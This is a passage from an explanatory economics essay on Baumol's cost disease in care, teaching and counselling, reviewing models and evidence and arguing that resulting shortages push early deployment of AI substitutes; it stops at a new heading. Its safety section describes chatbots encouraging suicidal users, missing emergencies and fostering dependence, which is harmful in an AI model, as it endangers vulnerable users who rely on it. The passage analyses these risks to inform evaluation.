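# Cost disease in care, teaching and counselling, and the pressure to deploy AI before it is safe

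## What is cost disease, and which services count as relational?

Cost disease, or the Baumol effect, is the rise in the relative cost of services whose productivity grows slowly. It happens because wages in those services must keep pace with wages elsewhere. Care, teaching and counselling are standard examples, since each consists largely of one person's time with another, and productivity gains in factories and software companies do not shorten that time. Economists have studied the effect since the 1960s, mostly as a problem for public budgets. It now also matters for AI policy, because a chatbot can tutor a pupil or hold a counselling-style conversation for very little money. People who cannot get the human service may turn to a chatbot before anyone has shown that it does them more good than harm.

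The theory began with the performing arts. William Baumol and William Bowen, two economists at Princeton, wanted to know why orchestras and theatres were always short of money. Their best-known example, reprinted in New Music USA's *New Music Economics (Part 2)*, is a 45-minute Schubert quartet. Performing it takes three hours of work across the four players, and nobody has found a way to reduce that much. In *Performing Arts* (1966), Baumol and Bowen estimated that output per hour in the economy as a whole had grown by roughly 2 per cent a year over the previous half-century. A carmaker can pay higher wages out of such growth, but when an orchestra raises its players' pay, the full increase is added to the cost of the concert, because the players' labour is what the audience pays for.

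### The two-sector model

Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, turned this observation into a small model. The economy has a stagnant sector, where output per hour of work stays constant, and a progressive sector, where it grows at a rate r. Call them services and goods. If L₁ and L₂ are the hours of work in each, a and b are constants and t is time in years, then output is:

- Services: Y₁ = aL₁
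- Goods: Y₂ = bL₂eʳᵗ

One wage holds in both sectors and rises with productivity in goods, so that at time t it equals Weʳᵗ. Baumol leaves out every cost except labour. The cost of one unit is then the wage bill divided by output:

- Services: C₁ = Weʳᵗ × L₁ ÷ aL₁ = Weʳᵗ/a
- Goods: C₂ = Weʳᵗ × L₂ ÷ bL₂eʳᵗ = W/b

The cost of goods stays constant, while the cost of services rises at rate r. Dividing the cost of services by the cost of goods gives C₁/C₂ = (b/a)eʳᵗ. The wage cancels out, so the ratio does not depend on general inflation or on how fast pay rises, as long as pay rises equally in both sectors.

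That proviso depends on people's freedom to change jobs. Wages in one line of work can lag for a while, but an employer who lets the gap widen forever will run out of staff. Costs still rise when wages only partly keep up. Baumol (1995), in *Health Care as a Handicraft Industry*, gives the example of musicians whose pay rises 2 per cent while pay elsewhere rises 4 per cent. The labour cost of each performance still goes up by 2 per cent.

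Suppose an hour of work in the goods sector yields 10 units of goods. An hour of counselling takes an hour of a counsellor's work, so it also costs 10 units. If output per hour in the goods sector grows by 2 per cent a year, it doubles in 35 years. The hour of counselling then costs 20 units, even though the counsellor does the same work as before and nobody has wasted anything or overcharged. The table shows how an economy with 100 hours of work to share out changes over time.

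| | At the start | After 35 years, same division of work | After 35 years, counselling grows in step with goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of counselling | 20 | 20 | 33 |
| Hours of work in goods | 80 | 80 | 67 |
| Units of goods | 800 | 1,600 | 1,333 |
| Cost of an hour of counselling, in goods | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Counselling as a share of all spending | 20% | 20% | 33% |

In the middle column, nobody has changed jobs. People have as much counselling as before and twice the goods, so this society can afford the more expensive service. At the start, 200 units of goods paid for all 20 hours. If the government holds the budget at 200 units, which is roughly what happens when it raises spending only in line with general inflation, the budget buys only 10 hours after 35 years. If it instead holds the budget at a fifth of national income, the budget grows to 400 units and still buys 20 hours.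 So in this model, keeping the old level of service never requires a higher tax rate. The rate has to rise only if people want more counselling than before, as in the last column.

Baumol made the same argument with American figures. Health care and education took less than a fifth of national spending in 1990. If their relative prices kept rising at the same rate and their share of real output stayed constant, they would take well over half by 2040, yet Americans could have more than 3.5 times as much of everything. (Baumol's assumed growth of 2 per cent a year for fifty years gives about 2.7 times, but the conclusion still holds.) Baumol called the belief that a richer country cannot pay for these services a fiscal illusion. But the argument applies to countries as a whole. The model assumes that everybody earns the same wage, so it leaves out poor people. A household whose income has not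 risen for 35 years really does face a price that has doubled.

How much of the service people keep buying depends on demand. If they spend the same fraction of their income on it, services shrink relative to goods but not in absolute terms, as in the middle column. Output falls outright where buyers can easily do without, and Baumol's examples are stately houses and hand-made pottery. College went the other way, since families kept paying the fees. If services keep their old proportion to goods, labour moves into services and the growth of the whole economy slows to r/(1 + Keʳᵗ), where K is the starting ratio of service hours to goods hours. In the example, growth falls from 1.6 to about 1.3 per cent a year. Coey (2025) warns against reading such a slowdown as poverty, because the measured rate falls only as goods become so cheap that they make up very little of total spending.

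### Why these services stay stagnant

The only premise Baumol considers essential is that technology, rather than historical accident, determines which of the two sectors an activity belongs to. In manufacturing, labour is a means to an end, and the buyer of an air conditioner neither knows nor cares how many hours went into it. In teaching, people judge quality partly by the amount of labour itself, which is why they worry about a primary school class of 50. Another obstacle, added in the later lecture, is that some work is hard to standardise. For example, a doctor has to find out what is wrong with each patient before treating them.

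Baumol called the division a matter of degree. A jet gets a visiting lecturer across the country faster, for example, and broadcasting put music within reach of millions. Measured productivity also depends on what is counted. Baumol grants in a footnote that a doctor's hour cured more in 1995 than in 1950, so a statistician who counted cures instead of hours would find less stagnation. *Paradoxes of the public sector productivity measurement* (2025) warns that standard productivity figures for schools and health services "can be seriously misleading". Only careful data work, not the model's algebra, can therefore show whether real prices and wages follow the model.

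### Relational services

Not every stagnant service is relational. Baumol's list of stagnant services includes postal delivery, car repair and street cleaning, and few people would object to a machine sweeping the street. In a relational service, the buyer pays partly for another person's attention, judgement or presence. The idea comes from *What will be scarce?* (2026) by the Chicago economist Alex Imas, who defines the relational sector as goods and services that buyers value partly because a human provides them. He includes teachers, nurses, therapists and childcare workers, as well as makers of bespoke suits and craft beer.

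A service may rely on people because machines can't do the work, or because buyers want a person even when a machine could do it. The difference matters for any forecast because engineers can remove a technical limit, sometimes within a year or two, but a better machine won't satisfy a client who wants to be heard by a person.

Imas's evidence for the preference comes mainly from luxuries. In one experiment, people bid for art prints, and being the only copy added 44 per cent to the value of a human-made print but only 21 per cent to that of an AI-generated one. Imas attributes the wider pattern to a desire for things that others want and cannot have. That desire may well explain the market in tailored suits, but it poorly describes why a frightened patient wants a nurse, so the case for counting care as relational has to rest on something else. In a comment on the essay, the economist Philip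 Trammell raised the broader objection that people are hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages and still spend almost nothing on human performers, presumably because inventors keep giving them other things to buy. People can therefore genuinely value the human touch and still spend their money on other things.

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School tried to separate the two sources of resistance. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, a summary of their 2025 working paper, they asked 2,357 American adults about a sample drawn from 940 occupations. Respondents rated each occupation twice, once for AI as it was then and once for an imagined AI that did the job better and more cheaply than people. Support for automation rose from 30 to 58 per cent of occupations. Support did not change for therapists, childcare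 workers and clergy, and respondents regarded using AI in those jobs as wrong in itself.

This is good evidence that many people hold the preference in principle. It is weaker evidence of what they would do when they needed help, because the survey compared the AI with a human worker who was available. Somebody who has been on a waiting list for four months is choosing between a chatbot and no help.

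### What is and is not relational in care, teaching and counselling

In all three services, automation is limited both by what machines can do and by people's preference for a person. Much of the care of frail or disabled people is physical, such as lifting, washing and dressing. The obstacle there is mostly technical, because a machine would have to be gentle and reliable enough to handle a fragile body. Some people might even prefer such a machine for help in the bathroom. Company over a meal is different, because its value lies in having another person there. In teaching, a language model can already explain long division to one pupil as many times as needed. Keeping thirty eleven-year-olds at work, or noticing that one of them has stopped trying, depends much more on an adult the children know.

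Counselling is probably the first of the three services that will get a substitute, because it has the lowest technical barrier: a session consists of talk, which language models can produce. The remaining obstacles are clients' wish for a person and doubt about whether a machine's talk does any good.

A good part of the working week in these jobs involves no relationship. Carers fill in medication records, teachers mark tests, counsellors write up notes, and somebody has to schedule the appointments. Doctors in the United States call their evening note-writing "pajama time", and the host of The Cognitive Revolution's *Cracking the Medical Code*, a podcast episode whose guest sells note-taking software, says it takes hours each day. AI that takes over such tasks augments workers, meaning that it helps them do the job, whereas substitution means that it does the job in their place. Clerical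 and relational work are not always easy to separate. Marking a multiple-choice test is clerical, but a comment on an essay may be the only personal attention a quiet pupil gets that week.

Augmentation can lower the cost of a service once, but it doesn't stop the cost from rising afterwards. Baumol saw this in broadcasting. Transmission became so cheap that live performance made up an ever larger share of the budget, and total costs began to rise as fast as those of a concert hall. Suppose a counsellor works 40 hours a week, 24 with clients and 16 on paperwork. If software did all the paperwork and clients filled the freed time, which is more client work than most counsellors could sustain, the cost of a client hour would fall by 40 per cent. That would be a large gain, especially for people on waiting lists. But the counselling itself would be no more productive, so with 2 per cent productivity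 growth elsewhere, the cost of a client hour, measured in goods, would return to its original level in about 26 years.

### From rising cost to unsafe AI

The argument that cost disease puts pressure on people to deploy AI before it is safe has four steps:

1. Care, teaching and counselling grow dearer relative to other things as productivity rises elsewhere.
2. Budgets and administered prices (those set by a government or insurer instead of by supply and demand) do not keep up, and the result is a shortage: more people want the service at the price they face than providers will supply at the price they are paid.
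3. People who are waiting, and the bodies responsible for serving them, turn to AI as a substitute.
4. Because the alternative is a queue or no service, regulators, managers and users accept weaker evidence of safety than they otherwise would.

Any of these steps can fail while the others hold. Quartet tickets have become more expensive without producing a queue, because promoters can raise the price, so rising costs alone don't explain a shortage. Shortages can also arise without cost disease, for instance when a government limits training places. And people may like a chatbot because it answers at three in the morning, whatever a human counsellor costs.

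*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) gives the proportional saving from using a machine instead of a person for a task as 1 − R/(AₖW), where W is the wage, R the price of capital and Aₖ its productivity. A rise in AₖW/R increases both this saving and the cost of labour-intensive public services. If a task costs 10 units of goods when a person does it and 4 when a machine does, the machine saves 60 per cent. If the person's cost rises to 20 and the machine's stays at 4, the saving rises to 80 per cent. Coey concludes more generally that inventors have a strong incentive to find substitutes for whatever the slow sector produces.

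Baumol foresaw a version of the danger long before AI could pose it. In *Symphony Orchestra Economics*, an interview with the Symphony Orchestra Institute, he said an orchestra could escape rising costs in the long run only by replacing professionals with amateurs or using fewer musicians. The 1967 paper describes amateur work as, in many fields, "a highly imperfect substitute". An AI counsellor may be better or worse than an amateur one, but one company can supply the same AI counsellor, with the same faults, to millions of people.

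### What "safe" means for such services

These services can cause several forms of harm, and a test that catches one can miss the rest. The most obvious is acute harm, such as when a chatbot encourages a suicidal user or a care tool gives the wrong dose. A system can also cause harm by missing an emergency, for example by continuing a breathing exercise after the user mentions chest pain or a plan to die. Each reply may look harmless to a reviewer who reads it alone, because the fault is that the system didn't stop and get help.

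Some harm to learning or relationships takes months to appear. A pupil who gets answers on demand may finish every exercise but learn less, and a lonely person may stop calling old friends because a companion app is so easy to use. Satisfaction scores don't reveal this harm, because both users may be delighted. Researchers can detect it only by following users over time and comparing them with similar people who did not use the tool. Loss of privacy can take even longer to appear. Clients tell counsellors things that could end their job or marriage, often about relatives who never agreed to this, and a company that stores those conversations can leak or sell them years later.

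Serious harms may also be rare, and small trials miss rare events. If 300 people use a tool and none comes to serious harm, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 100 (the usual 95 per cent upper bound is 3 divided by the number of users). At that rate, 10,000 out of a million users would be seriously harmed.

An AI service can be safe without being harmless, since human carers and counsellors also make mistakes and miss emergencies. Whether it is safe depends on what it is compared with. A tool might do better than six months on a waiting list and much worse than a trained counsellor. Deploying it is premature until there is evidence that its benefits exceed its harms for the people who will use it. That evidence has to come from similar people, because a trial on students with mild anxiety provides little evidence about someone in crisis who has been waiting for months.

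## Does the evidence show cost disease in care, teaching and counselling?

If cost disease is at work, prices should rise fastest where productivity grows slowest, and pay in stagnant services should keep up with pay elsewhere. American price data fit the first prediction well. The evidence on pay is mixed, because pay has risen a lot for teachers and doctors but has fallen far behind in some other stagnant services.

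### Prices and productivity

Nordhaus (2008), in *Baumol's Diseases*, used American industry data for 1948 to 2001 and found that relative prices clearly rose in industries with slow productivity growth. Real output in those industries fell relative to the rest of the economy, so buyers on the whole moved away from what had become more expensive. Helland and Tabarrok (2019), in *Why Are the Prices So Damn High?*, ran a similar test on 139 industries, including services, for 1987 to 2016. They used multifactor productivity, which is growth in output beyond what extra labour, capital, energy, materials and bought-in services explain. Slow productivity growth again went with rising prices. They then sorted the industries into sixteen groups by productivity growth and by the share of workers with a college education. Prices rose most in the group with the slowest productivity growth and the highest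 share of graduates, a description that fits teaching and medicine.

Part of this pattern may come from how output is measured. Statisticians often calculate an industry's real output by dividing its revenue by a price index. If the index misses an improvement in quality, it overstates the price rise and understates productivity growth, and that error alone would produce the pattern cost disease predicts. Helland and Tabarrok argue that the differences are too large for measurement error to explain. Manufacturing productivity grew sixfold relative to health, education and government services between 1950 and 2010.

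After inflation, American schooling cost 5.3 times as much in 2016 as in 1950, college 5.9 times as much and health care more than three times as much, while the price of consumer goods fell by almost half. Relative to goods, the price of education rose about 3.6 per cent a year and that of health care at least 2.6 per cent. Wong (2026), in *The Skill Content of AI*, gives a much lower range of 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points a year for health care, education and personal services. That range is hard to reconcile with Helland and Tabarrok's series, which Wong cites for it.

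Vincent (2026), in *You Don't Understand the 'Chart of the Century'*, discusses the economist Mark Perry's chart of American prices since 2000, which shows that childcare, hospital services and college tuition have become much more expensive, while televisions, software and clothing have become cheaper. Vincent reproduces the shape of the chart using only Baumol's model, but with productivity growth rates picked for illustration, such as zero for hospitals and 18 per cent a year for televisions. This shows only that cost disease could have produced the pattern.

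### American schools and medicine

Helland and Tabarrok examined where spending on schools and medicine went. Real spending per pupil rose from $2,311 in 1950 to $12,673 in 2013, though the maths scores of 17-year-olds have hardly changed since 1978. The cost of instruction per teacher, nine-tenths of which is pay and benefits, rose from $33,875 to $88,626, and schools also hired more teachers per pupil. In medicine, real spending per person rose from $1,185 in 1960 to $10,363 in 2016. The real incomes of doctors and nurses tripled, and the number of each per person more than doubled.

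The table uses these figures to split the growth in spending into dearer labour and everything else. The results are rough because the table uses teachers' and doctors' pay to estimate all labour costs, except for schools in 1980–2007, where it uses spending per member of staff. Only the dearer-labour column can reflect cost disease, because a school that hires more staff per pupil is buying more of the service.

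| Percentage growth per year | Real spending per pupil or person | From dearer labour | From more staff and other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schools, 1950–2013 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Schools, 1980–2007 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Health care, 1960–2016 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

For medicine, even the figure for rising labour costs may overstate cost disease. Cost disease involves pay keeping pace with the rest of the economy, but doctors' incomes tripled while average incomes rose by only half. If doctors' pay had grown only as fast as the average, it would have added 0.7 points a year instead of 2.0. Helland and Tabarrok attribute the excess to the rising value of skilled labour across the economy, since hospitals have to compete for people who could have become lawyers or engineers. This is a reasonable extension of Baumol's argument, but an artificial scarcity of doctors would have the same effect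 on their pay.

Critics have focused on wages. Slate Star Codex's *Followup On The Baumol Effect* (2019) disputes that pay in high-productivity sectors has risen enough to drive the effect. *Tabarrok and the Baumol effect, reconsidered*, a post on the economist Arnold Kling's website, argues that pure cost disease would have raised the pay of barbers and waiters too, and that this has not happened. Helland and Tabarrok's own figures support this for barbers and bus drivers, whose real incomes have barely moved since 1960. The objection is strong for services that need little formal training but weaker for graduate work, where the 139-industry test found the largest price rises.

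### Health spending across countries

Price indices for health care are unreliable, so Hartwig (2008), in *What drives health care expenditure?*, devised a test that doesn't use them. If hospitals must match pay rises elsewhere without matching the productivity gains, health spending should grow faster when wages across the whole economy rise faster than productivity. Hartwig found this relationship in data from 19 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies.

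The result is in dispute. Atanda, Menclova and Reed (2018), in *Is health care infected by Baumol's cost disease?*, derived their own predictions from a two-sector model and found little support for them in OECD data. Atanda and Reed (2020), in *Not Evidence for Baumol's Cost Disease*, reproduced Hartwig's figures but concluded that Hartwig had tested the wrong hypothesis and that the right test strongly rejects cost disease in the same data. Hartwig published a reply under the same title. Celebi, Hartwig and Sandqvist (2024), in *Baumol's Cost Disease in Acute vs. Long-term Care*, cite ten later studies supporting the original finding and do not mention the replications.

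Celebi and colleagues extended the test to 23 countries and the years 1971 to 2019. They ran thousands of regressions with different control variables to check whether the choice of controls affected the result. For each extra percentage point by which wage growth exceeded productivity growth, spending on long-term care grew on average by 0.92 points more, and spending on all other health care by 0.69 points more. The difference is consistent with long-term care being more labour-intensive, although the team found little difference between the two in its simpler regressions. They describe the results as correlations.

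Hartwig's method also has a more basic problem, which is visible in Atanda and Reed's data. After inflation, the gap between wage growth and productivity growth equals the growth in labour's share of national income, and in this sample that share did not grow on average. Because the gap averages zero, it can help explain why spending rises faster in some years than in others, but not why it has grown for fifty years. In Baumol's model, labour receives all the income, so its share never changes and the test would not detect cost disease even at full strength. Atanda and Reed are therefore probably right that Hartwig's method does not test the theory, though this doesn't show that the theory is false.

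Other versions of the test give smaller or vaguer results. Colombier (2017), in *Drivers of Health‐Care Expenditure*, adjusted Hartwig's variable and concluded from data on 20 countries that cost disease "partly affects" health care. According to Celebi and colleagues, that kind of adjustment shrinks the estimated effect about tenfold. Pomp (2008), in *Rising health spending, new medical technology and the Baumol effect*, found that 1 per cent growth in productivity across the economy goes with about 0.5 per cent growth in real health spending. But higher productivity also makes people richer, so spending may rise because richer people want more health care.

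### Rising incomes

The economists Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri examined that possibility in a 2021 paper in *Econometrica* on structural change, the long shift of work and spending from farming to manufacturing and then to services. Imas reports that they attribute over 75 per cent of this shift to rising incomes and about a quarter to changes in relative prices. People can eat only so much, so as they grow richer they spend a larger share of their money on restaurants, schools and doctors.

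This finding about where spending and jobs go is consistent with services becoming more expensive. Cost disease explains the relative cost of an hour of service, which in Baumol's model doesn't depend on how much people buy. Comin and colleagues' result does weaken the looser claim that cost disease accounts for all the growth of the service economy. If most of that growth reflects what richer people want, a rising education or care budget is partly a choice to buy more.

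The estimate also covers very broad sectors, and health care may not follow the average. Helland and Tabarrok describe a study of oil booms by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo, which found that health spending rises less than proportionally when a region's income rises. Rising incomes alone would then shrink health care's share of spending. Rude and Weber (2024), in *Is Baumol's Cost Disease Really a Disease?*, offer a different reason for its growing share. Using German household data, they estimate that people do not readily replace health care with other things when its relative price rises, so they keep buying it and its share of their spending grows. They add that this may be what households want, in which case it would not need fixing.

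In *Disease or Utopia?* (2014), Xin Chen and a co-author compared the two explanations for teaching. If rising productivity in manufacturing affected schools only by making people richer, schools would hire more teachers per pupil. In American data, it instead reduced the number of teachers per pupil, as one would expect if teachers became more expensive and schools had to economise. The number of teachers per pupil still rose over the long run, so some other influence must have outweighed this one.

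### Rival explanations

Limits on supply explain costs in medicine better than in teaching. The United States has fewer doctors per person than most European countries and pays them more, which is what a restriction on entry would produce, though American pay is high for all skilled work. Helland and Tabarrok found almost no link between how heavily an industry is regulated and how fast its prices grow. But they measured regulation from the text of the federal code, and states do most of the licensing of occupations and set most of the staffing rules for childcare. A licence alone does not guarantee high pay, since states also license barbers, who earn little. In childcare, a limit on the number of children per worker raises the price when a state tightens it. After that, the limit reinforces cost disease by preventing any growth in the number of children per worker.

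Subsidies help explain how much health care and college education people buy. Vincent describes an argument, known as "cost disease socialism", that governments push up prices by raising demand through insurance and student loans while restricting supply. Nordhaus found that buyers usually buy less from stagnant industries, yet Americans have bought more of doctors' and teachers' time. Helland and Tabarrok treat this increase as a sign of cost disease, because they expect higher costs from waste or regulation to drive buyers away. But subsidies also raise price and quantity together, so this test cannot distinguish their effect from cost disease.

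Historical and international comparisons are more useful. William Bowen estimated that an index of educational costs rose twentyfold between 1905 and 1966, while costs across the economy rose less than fourfold. Most of that period came before large federal student loan programmes. Vincent notes that costs have diverged in the same way in Canada, Germany and Britain, whose health and education systems differ greatly from the American ones. Vets are also a useful comparison with doctors because their skills are similar but, as the post on Kling's website observes, pet care gets no government subsidies. American vets' real incomes have doubled since 1960, while doctors' have tripled. The difference gives a rough idea of how much subsidies and tighter limits on entry might have added to doctors' incomes.

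Subsidy cuts matter more for college fees. At American public universities, the student's share of the cost rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 75 per cent between 2000 and 2015, so the rise in fees overstates the growth in the cost of teaching a student.

Administration explains why American medicine costs more than Canadian medicine. Each American doctor in office practice needs 2.2 administrative workers, about twice the Canadian number. Administration explains much less of the growth in costs. Helland and Tabarrok calculate that if it had been a tenth of health spending in 1950 and had caused the rise since, it would now take up 82 per cent. In public higher education, administration's share of spending stayed near 16 per cent from 1980 to 2014. Administrative costs still rose as the total budget grew, but no faster than other costs.

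Official price figures miss important gains in the quality of health care, but similar gains are hard to find in schools. *Baumol's disease and health care inflation*, a dissertation at the University of Alabama, estimates that official figures overstate health care inflation by up to 1 per cent a year, and that health care prices still rose faster than others. If the bias had been that large every year from 1950 to 2016, correcting for it would reduce a tripling of real prices to a rise of about 55 per cent. Flat test scores suggest that any such correction for education would be much smaller, though tests cover only part of what a school does for children.

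### The recorded-music objection

Technology has already produced substitutes for some supposedly stagnant services, and recorded music is the standard example. Helland and Tabarrok calculate that the labour for one performance of a Beethoven quartet cost 23 times as much in 2010 as in 1826, in line with the rise in real wages. But anyone who only wants to hear the piece can play a recording for almost nothing, so on this view the concert's cost hardly matters.

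Helland and Tabarrok reply that a recording is a substitute for a performance and does not make the players more productive. People listen to far more music than they did in 1826, but live music has still become more expensive. Each side is right about some buyers. Price series for stagnant services track the live version, so they overstate the loss to people who are satisfied with the substitute but are accurate for everyone else.

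Online courses and computer-based classes have partly done for teaching what recordings did for music. An online course may enrol 25,000 students. Only 5 to 15 per cent finish, but that is still 1,250 to 3,750 people, compared with 40 to 50 in a typical class at a large American university. People who finish an optional course are probably unusually motivated, though. At Virginia Tech, 8,000 students a year take introductory maths at computers, with a few instructors walking around to help, and pass rates have risen. But methods that work for university students may not work for a seven-year-old learning to read. In 2019 Helland and Tabarrok still counted education and medicine among the services that had resisted substitution.

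### How much of the growth is cost disease?

The evidence for cost disease is strongest in teaching. More expensive labour accounts for roughly 55 to 70 per cent of the growth in American spending per pupil. Most of that is probably cost disease, because teachers earn about what similar workers earn elsewhere and, by most estimates, their unions raise pay by only about 5 per cent. The rest of the growth comes mainly from smaller classes and more support staff.

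In medicine, the same arithmetic gives about a fifth if cost disease covers only pay rises that match average incomes, and about half if it also includes the rising price of skilled labour. Nobody in this literature has made a comparable calculation for the care of frail people and small children. The work is about as stagnant as work can be, but its wages are only weakly linked to wages elsewhere. Vincent points out that care workers have a largely separate labour market and have long earned less than average. If their pay had followed that of American barbers since 1960, an hour of care would cost barely more in real terms than it did then.

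The evidence on counselling is even thinner. None of these tests separates counselling from other health care, and Celebi and colleagues put everything except long-term care, from counselling to surgery, into one category. The argument for cost disease in counselling rests on analogy. A session takes as long as it ever did, and counsellors are usually graduates, like the workers in the industries where prices rose most. If American counsellors' pay had risen in line with average incomes since 1960, a session would cost about 50 per cent more in real terms, or three times as much if their pay had kept up with doctors' pay. That range is too wide to establish whether cost disease is the main reason counselling is expensive.

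## Why do rising costs turn into shortages?

Rising costs cause a lasting shortage only when something stops prices, pay or the number of workers from adjusting. When a vet's wage bill rises, the vet charges more, and everyone willing to pay the new price still gets an appointment. In care, teaching and counselling, the usual obstacle is that a government, council or insurer pays most of the bill and sets the amount.

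### Fees below what providers can earn elsewhere

Many American therapists stay out of insurers' networks and charge clients directly rather than accept the insurer's fee. *State of the Behavioral Health Workforce, 2025* (National Center for Health Workforce Analysis, 2025), a federal government report, reports that in 2016 only 43 per cent of psychiatrists and 19 per cent of other mental health providers belonged to any of the 531 networks in the insurance marketplaces created by the Affordable Care Act. Providers mostly blame low fees and paperwork, which is unpaid and so reduces what they earn per hour. In many states, a family doctor gets more than a psychiatrist for the same mental health service, so these fees don't follow the cost of the work.

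A fee can fall too low without anybody cutting it. Suppose an insurer pays counsellors $100 a session, of which the client contributes $20. Counsellors offer 1,000 sessions a week, and clients want 1,000. Over the next ten years, pay in other jobs grows 2 per cent a year faster than inflation, but the insurer raises its fee only in line with inflation. In constant prices, a session would now have to pay $122 to be as attractive relative to other work as it was at the start. If the number of insured sessions falls in proportion to the fee's relative value, counsellors offer 1,000 × 100/122, or about 820. Clients still pay $20 and still want 1,000, so there is a shortage of about 180 sessions a week. If treatment takes ten sessions, about 82 people can start each week, down from 100.

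Each week, 100 people now ask for treatment and 82 start it. If nobody left the queue, it would grow by 18 a week and pass 900 within a year. But some people leave because they recover, pay privately or try something else, such as a chatbot. If 2 per cent of those waiting leave each week, the queue settles at 900, since 2 per cent of 900 is 18. Those who stay wait about ten weeks. A manager watching the length of the list would see a stable service, although 18 people a week are still leaving before they are treated.

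The table compares this with two other ways to deal with the higher cost. In the last column, demand is assumed to fall by five sessions a week for every extra dollar charged to clients.

| After ten years, in constant prices | Insurer holds the fee | Insurer pays the full increase | Fee is free to rise and clients pay the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee per session | $100 | $122 | $114 |
| Client's share | $20 | $20 | $34 |
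| Sessions wanted per week | 1,000 | 1,000 | 930 |
| Sessions offered per week | 820 | 1,000 | 930 |
| Who bears the cost | People in the queue | Everyone who pays premiums | Clients, including those who drop out |

### Shortage and unaffordability

In the last column nobody waits, but 7 per cent of the sessions people used to want have become too expensive for them. This is unaffordability, meaning the service is available but many people can't pay for it. From the outside it looks much like a shortage, since people go without help in both cases.

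Americans seeking counselling face both long waits and high prices. A counsellor with no openings at the insurer's fee may still have room for a client who pays the full price. The National Center's report gives a national average wait of 48 days for mental health and addiction services, and 6 in 10 psychologists take no new patients. Among adults with a mental illness who felt they needed treatment and didn't get it, 65 per cent gave cost as one of the main reasons.

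Higher fees or more counsellors can relieve a shortage, but people who cannot afford treatment need insurance cover or money to pay for it. The wrong remedy can do harm. If the insurer in the example abolished the $20 charge but left the fee at $100, more people would ask for treatment, counsellors would offer no extra hours, and the queue would grow. Raising the fee to $122 would clear the queue but would not help people without insurance.

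### Pay scales and care rates

Public employers usually pay teachers on a fixed scale, so a maths teacher and a history teacher with the same experience earn the same, although the maths graduate often has better offers elsewhere. UNESCO's fact sheet *The teachers we need for the education we want* (2023) suggests that such offers may draw science and maths teachers out of the profession, and notes that maths teachers in Rwanda left at a higher rate than their colleagues. Teachers in general also earn less than similarly qualified professionals in about two-fifths of 68 countries, according to 2026 UNESCO figures cited in a Chinese newspaper report, *实现教育2030目标需新增5000万名教师* (穆, 2026).

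A school can't put children on a waiting list, so when it lacks teachers, it makes classes larger or has less qualified adults teach them. Parents may not notice this kind of shortage for a year or more. *How the U.S. Teaching Profession Compares to Global Peers* (Sparks, 2026) cites a report from the Maryland governor's office that 4 per cent of the state's teaching posts are vacant, which leaves nearly 1,600 classrooms without an experienced teacher.

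Councils or national insurance schemes often pay for social care. Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, found in 2017 that people who paid for their own place in a care home paid about 41 per cent more than councils did in the same homes. It concluded that many council fees didn't cover the full cost of a place. A home can survive on such fees if it has enough private residents, and it has good reason to prefer them. Japan's government sets fees for long-term care nationally. In 2024 it cut the basic fee for home visits, although providers were already struggling to find home helpers. Wages come out of these fees, so a provider can't easily raise pay when a nearby warehouse does.

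### Employers' power and training places

An employer with few local rivals may leave posts vacant even when it has the money to fill them. Suppose a care home employs ten carers at £12 an hour and would have to offer £13 to attract an eleventh. If it pays everyone the same, the new carer adds £23 an hour to its wage bill, made up of £13 for the new carer and an extra £1 for each of the other ten. The home may prefer to keep advertising at £12, even if nobody applies. The economists Elena Prager and Matt Schmitt tested this idea on American hospital mergers in a 2021 paper. Pay growth slowed for nurses and others with skills specific to hospitals, but only where the merger greatly reduced local competition for staff. The explanation therefore fits a town with one big hospital much better than a large city, where a nurse can change employers without moving house.

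Limits on training slow any recovery from a shortage. In 1997 the US Congress capped the number of hospital training posts for doctors funded by Medicare, the public insurance for older people, and it has added few since. A psychiatrist spends four years in such a post after medical school, so a post that opens in 2027 produces its first psychiatrist in 2031. A cap on training alone makes a service expensive without creating a queue, but when the fee is also fixed, the cap makes the queue hard to shorten, because a public payer that offers more money mostly attracts staff from other payers.

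### Is care bound to be scarce?

In all these explanations, shortages come from rules and institutions that somebody could change. Comelli is more pessimistic and argues in *Capitalism doesn’t care. Care as an economics of shortage* that care is scarce by nature. The paper combines Baumol's model with the work of János Kornai, a Hungarian economist who studied why socialist economies had constant shortages. Kornai's explanation relied on "soft budget constraints". The state rescued its firms when they lost money instead of letting them go bankrupt, so they had little reason to cut costs or innovate.

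Comelli regards care as an extreme case. People can't live without it, so somebody has to provide it whatever it costs, and it has almost no budget constraint. Supply is limited because an hour a carer spends with one person is not available to another. Competition doesn't help much, since nobody can store care for later and few people compare prices in an emergency. Baumol's model explains why this shortage grows while cheap goods become plentiful in the rest of the economy.

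On this account, a society can pass the rising cost to one of three groups. Customers can pay more or accept a worse service, as in the United States. Families, in practice mostly women, can do the work unpaid, which Comelli associates with the Christian Democratic welfare states of western Europe. Taxpayers can fund it, as in the Nordic countries. Comelli also borrows Kornai's observation that planners dealt with shortages by increasing quantity and ignoring quality. The equivalent in care is to give each nurse more patients. Official statistics may not show the drop in quality, because a ward that halves the time nurses spend with each patient can still report that it has no waiting list.

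The claim that care must always be scarce is much weaker. Comelli writes that increasing the supply of care makes it more expensive. But in Baumol's equations, which Comelli's paper reproduces, the cost of an hour doesn't depend on how many hours people buy. Workers also move into the sector when somebody pays for more care. According to Haver Analytics' *AI, Baumol, and the Healthcare Hump* (2025), jobs in health and social care have grown three to four times as fast as all jobs in the United States, Britain and Japan since the end of 2023.

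The comparison with Kornai's firms also partly fails, because those firms could overspend and expect a rescue, whereas a care home that loses money on council residents has to stop taking them or close. Care resembles a planned economy mainly because officials set its prices. Vets also do skilled work by hand and treat emergencies, but they can raise their prices.

Finally, Comelli worries that slower productivity growth would make the cost of care overwhelming. In Baumol's model, however, a slowdown would also slow the rise in wages, and therefore in the cost of care. The slowdown becomes dangerous when the population is ageing, because people then have to pay for the extra care out of incomes that are barely growing. Eggleston (2018) applies Kornai's ideas to health care more cautiously, describing a "shortage within surplus" that rich economies can address through innovation, though they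 will find it hard to share the benefits fairly.

### How large are the shortages?

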